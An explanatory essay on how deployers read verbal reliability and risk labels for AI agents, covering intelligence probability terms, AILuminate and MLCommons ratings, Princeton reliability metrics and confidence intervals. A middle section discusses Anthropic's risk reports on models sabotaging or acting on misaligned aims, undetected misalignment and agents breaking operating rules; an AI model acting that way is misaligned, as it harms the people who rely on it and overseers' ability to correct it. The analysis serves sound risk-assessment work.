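# Verbal Reliability Ratings for AI Agents: How Deployers Read Them and How to Make Them Useful

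## What a reliability label is and why its wording matters

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code or changing records. Suppose a company is considering using one to process its suppliers' invoices. The agent would open each invoice, match it to an order, enter the amount and schedule the payment. A testing firm has tried out the agent and summed up the results in one word, "reliable". The company now has to decide whether to let the agent work alone or keep a clerk checking every entry.

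The right choice depends on the agent's accuracy, which the word "reliable" doesn't specify. Suppose the company handles 2,000 invoices a month, checking each one costs $2, and each uncaught mistake costs $100 to fix. Suppose also, optimistically, that the clerk catches every mistake. Checking then costs $4,000 a month. An agent that gets 99% of invoices right makes 20 mistakes a month, which cost $2,000 if nobody checks, so the company should let it work alone. An agent that gets 95% right makes 100 mistakes, which cost $10,000, so the company should have the clerk check its work. The break-even accuracy is 98%, but a tester could naturally describe either agent as "reliable".

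The company here is the deployer, the person or organisation that decides whether, where and under what supervision to use an agent. Its 98% is a decision threshold, the success rate above which a given deployer does better by using the agent (in this case, unchecked) than by not using it. Reliability is how consistently an agent does its task correctly under stated conditions, including how it behaves when conditions vary and how badly it fails. "Reliable" is a reliability label, a word or short phrase from a small ordered set that sums up an agent's reliability.

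Reliability labels are closely related to verbal probability terms, which are words or phrases for a chance, such as "likely" or "very unlikely". Researchers have studied these terms for decades. "Reliable" is not strictly a word for a chance, but a deployer who wants to act on it has to turn it into one. People have trouble doing that with ordinary chance words, a problem that first became famous in intelligence work.

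### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the drafting. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that a few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, probably its most important reader, asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

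Kent then asked his fellow Board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. This seems to have shaken him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, and reasonably so. If the Board had shared one meaning, a footnote could have explained it to readers, but the members had agreed on a phrase without noticing that they disagreed about the odds. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the earlier ones had the same problem.

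He and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but gave that up because the evidence never justified such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. They then started from the numbers and used only five steps. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even", 50%, give or take 10; "probably not", 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not", 7%, give or take 5. They reserved "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for important things whose odds nobody could estimate.

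The chart never became official. Some colleagues, whom Kent nicknamed the poets, thought he was forcing a false precision on language. He conceded that many readers are poets too and won't notice a careful definition, however hard the writer works on it. People also kept using synonyms that weren't on the chart, some of which came from the CIA's leadership. Kent recalled that "we believe" came from General Smith, who ran the agency, and that nobody was willing to correct him.

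Other offices meanwhile built their own scales. One research project sorted military units into "firm", "highly probable", "probable" and "possible". The people who devised that scale told Kent that "firm" meant something like 90–95%, though readers would naturally take it to mean certain. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent meant by "probable", and "probable" for his "almost certain". Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that appeared alongside Kent's article, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Calling an AI agent "reliable" also makes it sound certain to succeed, when the standard behind the label could just as easily be 90%.

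### The official word lists

US intelligence agencies tried expressing uncertainty in numbers before they adopted fixed words. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages into two of its main product lines. According to a historical article from the CIA, the experiment was partly a response to White House dissatisfaction with the intelligence it was getting. The push for a common standard came much later, after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which the National Intelligence University says contained unexplained language about confidence. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether analysts properly expressed their uncertainty, and in 2007 Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) turned the requirement into a rule for analysts.

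The version now in use comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires an analyst who states a likelihood to choose from one of two parallel sets of seven terms. Each term has a band, which is the numeric range assigned to it. An ordered set of terms with a published band for each is a numerically bounded scheme, and several other bodies have adopted one. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016), which a standards catalogue now lists as inactive, had five terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has seven main terms, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

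| ICD 203 (ODNI) | NATO, 2016 | IPCC (Mastrandrea and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | – | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: more than 90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Likely / probable: 55–80% | Likely: 60–90% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | Even chance: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
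| Unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: less than 10% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | – | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

A US analyst would call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", while a NATO analyst would call it "likely". If the chance were 58%, the US analyst would call it "likely", but under the other two schemes it would fall in the middle category, near even odds. So a reader who has learned one scheme will misread labels from another.

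The IPCC's bands also overlap. A 95% chance is both "very likely" and "likely", because "likely" runs up to 100%. This lets a scientist who knows only that the chance is at least two in three write "likely" without setting an upper limit, but the word then no longer separates 70% from 97%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that few readers would guess the intended meaning, and contrast it with the separate bands of ICD 203. One report earlier, in the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, "likely" stopped at 90% and "very likely" covered 90–99%.

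A more recent list, in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), leaves gaps between terms. "Unlikely" covers about 25–35%, and the next term up, "realistic possibility", starts at about 40%. Kent wanted to ban adding modifiers to "possibility" in this way. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) observes that official lists vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them.

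The UK Government's reason for using words rather than numbers is that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. That argument is fair for a judgement about a foreign ministry's intentions, but weak for an agent that somebody has just run on several hundred invoices, because the quantitative data exist before anyone picks a word. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC writers to give a probability range or a full distribution, without the verbal terms, when they know enough to do so. There are also less flattering motives for using words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, mention that words take less effort to produce, and cite a suggestion by the psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom that forecasters may like them because a vague forecast is harder to check.

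None of these lists would suit the invoice company unchanged. Their terms cover the whole range from 0 to 100%, but any agent that people would consider trusting with payments unsupervised has a success rate near the top of that range. The company's threshold of 98% falls inside the highest ICD 203 band, so even if the testers and the company both took "almost certain" to mean 95–99%, the company still would not know whether to keep the clerk.

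### From test data to decision

Information about an agent passes through four stages: the test data, the label, the reader's estimate and the decision. Suppose the testers gave the invoice agent 400 invoices and it handled 380 correctly, a success rate of 95%. They label it "reliable" because their own scale uses that word for rates of 90% or more. The finance manager takes the word to mean about 99%, which is above the 98% threshold, and takes the clerk off checking. This leaves the company $6,000 a month worse off than if it had kept the clerk, even though nobody was careless or dishonest. A manager can also make the opposite error, reading "reliable" as 95% when the true rate is 99.5% and so paying for checks that cost more than they save.

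Most research on verbal probability terms is about how readers turn a label into an estimate. It usually measures agreement, meaning how closely a reader's numeric interpretation of a word matches the band its author intended. High agreement would have prevented the finance manager's misreading. But if the agent was tested on 400 clean digital invoices and half of the company's real ones are crooked scans, the manager could read the label exactly as intended and still have the wrong estimate.

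The intelligence and climate schemes also separate how likely something is from how good the grounds are for saying so, while the word "reliable" combines the two. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading "high confidence" as a probability. An agent that succeeded on 19 of 20 invoices and one that succeeded on 1,900 of 2,000 have the same success rate, but a deployer has far better grounds for trusting the second figure. If both agents are labeled "reliable", the deployer can't tell which was tested more.

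### Applying the evidence to agents

No published experiment appears to have measured what success rates deployers infer from reliability labels for AI agents. The existing evidence comes from other fields. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, statements from US intelligence reports, such as one that Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. Mandel and Irwin gave 1,202 online panelists in Canada and the United States a single made-up forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Any conclusion about agents drawn from such studies is a prediction, and it could be wrong for several reasons.

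A safe guess is that deployers will disagree widely about what a label means, as survey respondents do, even though deployers may be specialists with their own money at stake. The members of Kent's Board were professional estimators who had worked over the text themselves, and their readings still ran from 20% to 80%. Wintle and colleagues cite work on weather forecasters, who are trained to tie particular phrases to particular numbers but whose interpretations still varied when the context changed. The exact percentages from public panels probably will not carry over to deployers.

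A reliability label also differs from a one-off forecast in what it describes. Yugoslavia in 1951 would either be invaded or not, and one outcome could hardly show whether 65% had been the right figure. An agent does the same kind of task thousands of times, so its success rate can be counted, which ought to make a label easier to define and check. But success can be counted per task or per day, an ambiguity that one-off forecasts mostly avoid. An agent that gets 99% of invoices right will get through a day of 100 invoices without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if its mistakes are independent of one another. A tester who counts invoices and a manager who thinks in days could both say "99%" and mean different levels of reliability. The success rate also doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are, and paying the wrong supplier is much worse than entering the wrong date.

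Finally, a deployer can watch the agent at work, whereas readers of the Yugoslavia estimate could not watch the Kremlin. Watching quickly corrects large misreadings. If the true rate is 95%, a clerk who checks the first 100 invoices will almost certainly find a mistake, and the manager who expected 99% will soon have doubts. Misreadings about rare failures take much longer to correct. An agent that sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account has about a 90% chance of making no such error in 100 checked payments. And no one will be counting errors if the company has already removed the clerk because of how it read "reliable".

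## Verbal ratings already used for AI systems

The invoice company could find several official ratings of AI systems, but hardly any that describe how often an agent gets its work right. The best-developed public scheme grades chatbots on how rarely they give harmful answers. Leading developers rate how dangerous their own models are. A scheme for agents exists only in outline. To use any of these ratings, a deployer has to know what the testers measured, who chose the word and whether it is based on a number.

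### AILuminate's grades for chatbots

AILuminate is a safety test from the nonprofit MLCommons. The test, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), gives a chatbot prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and specialized advice. A panel of AI models judges which answers break a written standard, and people check a small share of those judgements. The official test uses 12,000 prompts that MLCommons keeps private. The percentage of answers that break the standard determines the chatbot's grade, which is Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent.

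Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade for people without technical training who must make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a system. Experts can look at separate grades for each category.

Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, a violation rate of 0.1%. The other four grades depend on how a chatbot's violation rate compares with that of a reference system. The last two columns below show the grades for two made-up reference rates.

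| Grade | Boundary | Reference rate 2% | Reference rate 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times the reference rate | 0.1–1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3–6% | 0.6–1.2% |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more | 6% or more | 1.2% or more |

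A chatbot with a violation rate of 1.5% is rated "Good" against the first reference system and "Poor" against the second, although its behaviour is the same. If the reference rate fell to 0.2%, no chatbot could be rated "Very Good", because the cutoff for that grade, half the reference rate, would equal the 0.1% limit for "Excellent".

MLCommons sets the reference using the two best-scoring small systems (under 15 billion parameters) with relatively open weights, meaning that outsiders can download the trained model. The reference is the worse of their two scores, so at least two such systems are guaranteed to earn "Good" or better. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, so a chatbot will have to improve to keep its grade. MLCommons also sets a separate reference rate for each category, so "Good" for privacy and "Good" for hate speech can mean quite different violation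 rates.

Relative grades suit a buyer who has already decided to get a chatbot and wants one of the safer ones. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade means the risk is no higher than the reference system's, not that there is no risk. A buyer who will accept a chatbot only if its rate of bad answers is below some threshold needs the rate itself. The buyer would still have to adjust that rate, because the test prompts are designed to provoke bad answers and most customers aren't trying to.

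In the published results for the first version, four of 15 systems earned "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". None earned "Excellent". Mistral Large appears twice, as "Good" with a filter on its output and "Fair" without one. The grade therefore applies to the whole product, and a deployer who switches off the filter no longer has the product that earned "Good". MLCommons forbids developers to advertise a result for a system whose safety features differ from those it tested, and requires them to mark results from retired versions of the test as obsolete.

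The one-word grade hides a good deal of measurement error. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the plausible range for a result can span several grades. They designed the panel of AI judges to let few bad answers through, so it also flags many harmless ones. They argue that these false flags largely even out because the same judges score the reference system.

Comparing a chatbot with a reference system cancels only part of the judges' error. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 1% then scores about 2%, and a reference system with a true rate of 2% scores about 3%. The true ratio is 0.5, which qualifies as "Very Good", but the measured ratio is about 0.67, which is only "Good". The "Excellent" grade doesn't use a reference system, so none of the error cancels. If the judges wrongly flagged more than one harmless answer in 1,000,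 even a chatbot with no violations would miss that grade.

For the invoice company, the larger problem is that AILuminate doesn't test agents. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer, with no actions in between. A system that never writes anything harmful can still pay the wrong supplier. The full title of the paper by Ghosh and colleagues calls AILuminate a "Risk and Reliability Benchmark", so a deployer in a hurry could easily mistake "Very Good" for a rating of accuracy.

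### The MLCommons ladder for agents

MLCommons is working on agents separately. It co-hosted the Agentic Reliability Evaluation Summit (ARES), which brought together 34 organisations. MLCommons asked its community what evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. The invoice company faces a similar problem. A group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce is now developing an open standard for agent reliability, whose four parts are correctness, safety, security and control.

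A second project, MLCommons' Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, already has a set of verbal ratings. Its intended users include deployers who are choosing a product. Each ladder covers one task, such as booking flights, and an agent has to do well enough at one level before MLCommons invests in testing it at the next.

| Level | Name | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Research | Performance on existing research tests |
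| 1 | Capable | Whether the agent can do the task in usual circumstances |
| 2 | Bounded | Whether it stays within the tasks it supports |
| 3a | Confidential | Whether it protects confidential information |
| 3b | Controlled | Whether it acts at the user's direction |
| 3c | Robust | Whether it handles unusual circumstances properly |
| 4 | Secure | Whether it withstands attacks |
| 5 | Reliable | Whether it behaves consistently and helpfully |

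MLCommons puts a percentage beside each rating word. In its example table, a made-up agent called BodegaBot scores 90% at "Capable", 95% at "Bounded" and 84% at "Controlled", but 23% at "Robust". The table lists it as "not eligible" for the two highest levels.

The invoice company would care most about the 90% beside "Capable". If that figure is a success rate, it is far below the company's threshold of 98%, and the company should keep the clerk. But the testing firm in the earlier example called any agent "reliable" if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. BodegaBot would meet that firm's standard but would not qualify for the "Reliable" test on the MLCommons ladder.

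Deployers could also misread "not eligible" as a failed test, when it means that nobody has run the test. Because the tests run in a fixed order, BodegaBot's poor score on unusual circumstances keeps it out of the security test, even though a company that worries mainly about fraudsters would want to know how it handles attacks. The pass marks are unclear too. The table implies only that the pass mark at "Capable" is somewhere between 54% and 90%. Researchers at Princeton instead publish a numeric profile of an agent's reliability, which doesn't require pass marks.

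### When "High" is a warning

A higher rating is better on both MLCommons scales, but a higher OpenAI capability rating means greater potential for severe harm. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm substantially easier, and "Critical" if it could create entirely new ones. OpenAI assigns the levels itself and uses them to decide what safeguards a model needs. The definitions describe kinds of harm and contain no success rates.

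A rating of "High" in cybersecurity means that a model could be of real help to an attacker, but a purchasing manager might read it as praise for the model's security. The rating also doesn't show how consistently the model does ordinary work.

### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes verdicts on their risks. The verdicts that have changed most concern misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developers would reject. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called it "very low, but not completely negligible".

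In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave almost the same verdict for Claude Opus 4.6, along with verdicts on three other risks. The risk from AI that automates research was "very low". The risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds was "low", with "substantial uncertainty". Just below the table of verdicts, Anthropic summed up all four risks as "low". So "low" meant a level above "very low" in the table, but covered both levels in the summary.

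In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) changed the rating to "low". The company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

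In its August argument, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic concludes that its claims support "very low" but that "we assess risk to be only low due to increased uncertainty". This adjustment can be sensible, because when an argument points to a tiny risk, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the argument is wrong. But it means that "low" now reflects Anthropic's confidence as well as the risk itself.

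In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the rating at "very low", so a reader who followed only the rating would have missed the increase. That reader would have noticed when the rating changed in August, but would not have learned that the main arguments still pointed to "very low".

None of these verdicts comes with a numeric range. Anthropic uses the 50% figure in the February report to describe the size of a harm, such as a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe (from 2% to 3%, for example), not how likely its models are to cause that increase. The definitions from the August report that thezvi discusses explain terms such as "severe" and "pervasive", but give no number for "low".

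### What a missing band leaves open

The lack of numbers matters because Anthropic bases its August verdict on smaller verbal judgements. It treats risk as expected harm, which is the chance that a kind of misalignment exists, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. For example, Anthropic calls severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model across many situations "very unlikely", and calls catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

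A reader trained on ICD 203, the US intelligence standard, would take "very unlikely" to mean 5–20%. If they also read "somewhat likely" as "likely" (55–80%), the chance that the harm would go unprevented would be 20–45%. If this kind of misalignment always ended in catastrophe unless something prevented it, multiplying the two ranges would give a 1–9% risk of catastrophe. With the IPCC's bands, the same words give a risk between 0% and about 3%.

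Anthropic presumably means a much smaller probability, since few people would call a 9% chance of catastrophe low, but its wording alone doesn't rule out that figure.

Verbal risk ratings are also hard to add up. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". As thezvi points out, the total risk must then be at least "low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the claims alone support a rating of "very low".

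The UK Government's argument for using words is stronger here than for an invoice agent, because nobody can measure the rate of catastrophes by running 2,000 trials. But Kent's chart gave rough ranges for judgements about one-off events, and Anthropic could do the same, for instance by saying whether "very low" means less than one in 100 or less than one in 10,000.

### Why the verdict is little use to a deployer

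Anthropic's reports cover the company's activities as a whole, especially its internal use of its own models, so "very low" does not describe the chance that a customer's agent will make a costly mistake. The April report explicitly excludes "honest mistakes" from the danger it assesses, and those are the mistakes the invoice company worries about.

The February and April reports do briefly describe reliability. In February Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.6 "highly capable, though not fully reliable" at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and "reliable" at a much smaller set of mostly simpler ones. In April it used nearly the same words for Claude Mythos Preview, but the harder tasks now took "hours or days". These are actual reliability labels, and they would be more useful to a deployer than the risk verdict. But Anthropic didn't give a success rate for "reliable" in those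 descriptions or list the tasks it applies to, so the invoice company couldn't tell whether the label covers its own work.

News coverage can also report a rating correctly but mislead readers about the harm involved. SiliconANGLE described the category whose rating had moved from "very low" to "low" as covering "smaller hazards". Anthropic defines the category by its contribution to catastrophes, and in February it judged the potential harm to be nearly as large as that of its other top concerns.

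### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these verdicts and usually accepted the word Anthropic chose. Bowman and colleagues report that METR endorsed their assessment of the risk in 2025 but questioned some of the evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed with "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, again with reservations.

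The May review was more critical (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the February verdict that the risk from automated research was "very low", but did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported it. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey about the use of the model provided little evidence. A deployer who saw only that both organisations had said "very low" would have missed this disagreement about the evidence, which bears directly on how far to trust the verdict.

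Agreement on a word is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can mean different things by it. The members of Kent's Board agreed on "serious possibility" but had different odds in mind. METR and Anthropic may well be closer in meaning than the Board's members were, but an outsider can't check without numbers.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models covered by the August report were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic expects trouble to begin when the pace of progress roughly doubles, and that in August it judged, with less confidence than before, that this had not happened. Two organisations can agree that risk is "low" while having different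 risks in mind, but a doubling is specific enough to bring out a disagreement, even if it is hard to measure.

The reviews also differ in how much the reviewers could see, so "Reviewed by METR" can mean quite different amounts of checking. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

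### What developers must tell deployers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is more direct. It requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to give deployers instructions that state the expected level of accuracy, the metrics behind it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. For the invoice company, the last requirement would mean a warning that accuracy drops on crooked scans. The Act doesn't prescribe wording for accuracy, but a provider who wrote only "highly accurate" would struggle to show that this gives both a level and a metric.

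As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Either way, an agent that only processes supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so its provider would have no such duty.

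Deployers of most other agents depend on what developers choose to publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by Leon Staufer and colleagues of 30 prominent agents, found that only four had their own system card, a document describing a system's abilities, tests and risks. For the other 26, a deployer might at best find a card for the underlying model. Such a card can't show how often the finished agent, with its own tools and permissions, processes an invoice correctly.

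## From test results to a single word

Suppose a testing firm does run the finished invoice agent with the tools and permissions it will have at work. The firm gets a large spreadsheet showing which invoices the agent got right, which steps it took, how long they took and what it did when the payment system timed out. To reduce this to one word, the firm has to average different kinds of measurement and place the result on one side of a cut-off. The rating usually omits the test conditions as well.

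### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) sets out in detail what such a spreadsheet could contain. It takes four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when given the same task again. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, is how often the agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm that does. The paper divides the four dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

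| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The agent always succeeds at a given task, or always fails |
| Consistency | Trajectory (distribution) | It uses the same mix of actions each time |
| Consistency | Trajectory (sequence) | It takes those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resource | Its cost and running time vary little |
| Robustness | Fault | Its accuracy holds up when tools fail |
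| Robustness | Environment | Its accuracy holds up when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Its accuracy holds up when users reword a request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Its stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | It is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong |
| Predictability | Brier score | Its confidence is near 100% when it succeeds and near 0% when it fails |
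| Safety | Compliance | It completes most tasks without breaking a rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | The violations that do happen are minor |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service tasks such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made a fifth of tool calls fail, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was in its answer. An AI judge checked whether the agents had broken any rules.

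The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is the average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency, robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent. They instead treat any worsening in safety as a violation of a hard constraint.

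Their separate safety score partly has the same problem. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor one on 4%, though most deployers would strongly prefer the second agent.

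### Reliability against accuracy

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but outcome consistency stayed low, and on GAIA the models got no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Most models handled failing tools well, but some still had trouble when a user rephrased a request.

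"Reliability" has an unusual meaning in these results, because Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be separate from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, the least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15 agents. The agent with the best overall reliability, 0.87, gets 74.6% of tasks right, so a deployer who read 0.87 as its success rate would overestimate it by about 12 percentage points.

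This definition matters in the debate over how fast agents are improving. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on tasks they are able to solve, newer models succeed in more of their repeated attempts. This held on every benchmark in the study except one about health. The paper's measure rewards repeated success, which is mostly what deployers care about. The Princeton score gives the same credit for repeated failure, so both findings can be right.

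In *New Paper*, which describes an earlier version of their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the choice of metrics is partly subjective. They note that a linear trend through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they doubt the trend will stay linear because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

The results are also getting old. In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It had no scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the finding of slow progress may not hold for the agents a deployer would buy today.

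Scores can also change when the agents have not. The first version of the outcome-consistency formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. Under the corrected formula, an agent that succeeds on four out of five attempts scores 0.36. The Princeton researchers also found that a component missing from their test software had made the agent fail every GAIA task that came with an Excel file. A company that keeps its invoices in spreadsheets could have rejected a good agent because of that error.

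### Same average, different agents

The tenth and eleventh agents in the tracker both have an overall reliability of 0.76, so both would be rated "fairly reliable" if that meant a score between 0.7 and 0.8. The tenth is more consistent and more robust, while the eleventh is better at judging when it is right. The eleventh is also more accurate, at 46.7% compared with 27.6%, and safer. It broke a rule on about 3% of tasks, while the tenth did so on about 16%.

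Agents can match on accuracy as well and still suit different jobs. Here are two invented ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices handled correctly | 75% | 75% |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Predictability | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Robustness | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overall reliability | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Agent A fails on handwritten invoices every time and always reports 100% confidence. It would suit a company that can sort its invoices beforehand, because a clerk can take the handwritten ones and leave the rest to the agent. Agent B fails on different invoices each time, but it usually flags the ones it is likely to get wrong. It would suit a company whose invoices arrive mixed together, if a clerk is available to handle the flagged ones.

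Neither arrangement would work with the other agent. Sorting the post doesn't help with Agent B, and Agent A never flags problems for the clerk.

Scores like these tend to converge as accuracy rises. An agent with the same 95.5% chance of success on every invoice already has an outcome consistency of 0.83. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. For agents good enough to handle payments, a deployer would learn more from a list of the mistakes than from a consistency score.

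### 191 invoices out of 200

Now suppose the testing firm considers only accuracy. It tries the agent on 200 invoices and the agent gets 191 right, or 95.5%. The firm has replaced its single cut-off with two bands, "reliable" for 90–95% and "highly reliable" for 95–99%, so it labels the agent "highly reliable".

Two more mistakes would have changed the label. Even if the agent's true success rate were 95.5%, a second test on 200 new invoices would put it in the lower band about 29% of the time by chance.

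A confidence interval shows how much the test has settled. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for success rates. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 (for 95% confidence), its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 191 out of 200, this gives an interval of about 91.7% to 97.6%. That includes much of both bands, so the firm can't tell from this test which word is right. No score out of 200 would produce an interval that fits entirely inside either band, so a firm that publishes bands this narrow needs bigger tests. If the observed rate stayed at 95.5%, this firm would have to test about 7,300 invoices before the lower end of the interval rose above 95%.

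The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 100%. If the agent got all 200 invoices right, that formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, implying certainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 98.1% to 100%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of how dependably models answer easy questions, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. Many of the models it tested scored 100% on one measure across 136 groups of questions, which gives an interval of 97.3–100%.

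The interval doesn't determine the label, but it seems to be enough for the invoice company to make its decision. The whole interval lies below the company's 98% threshold, so the company should keep the clerk.

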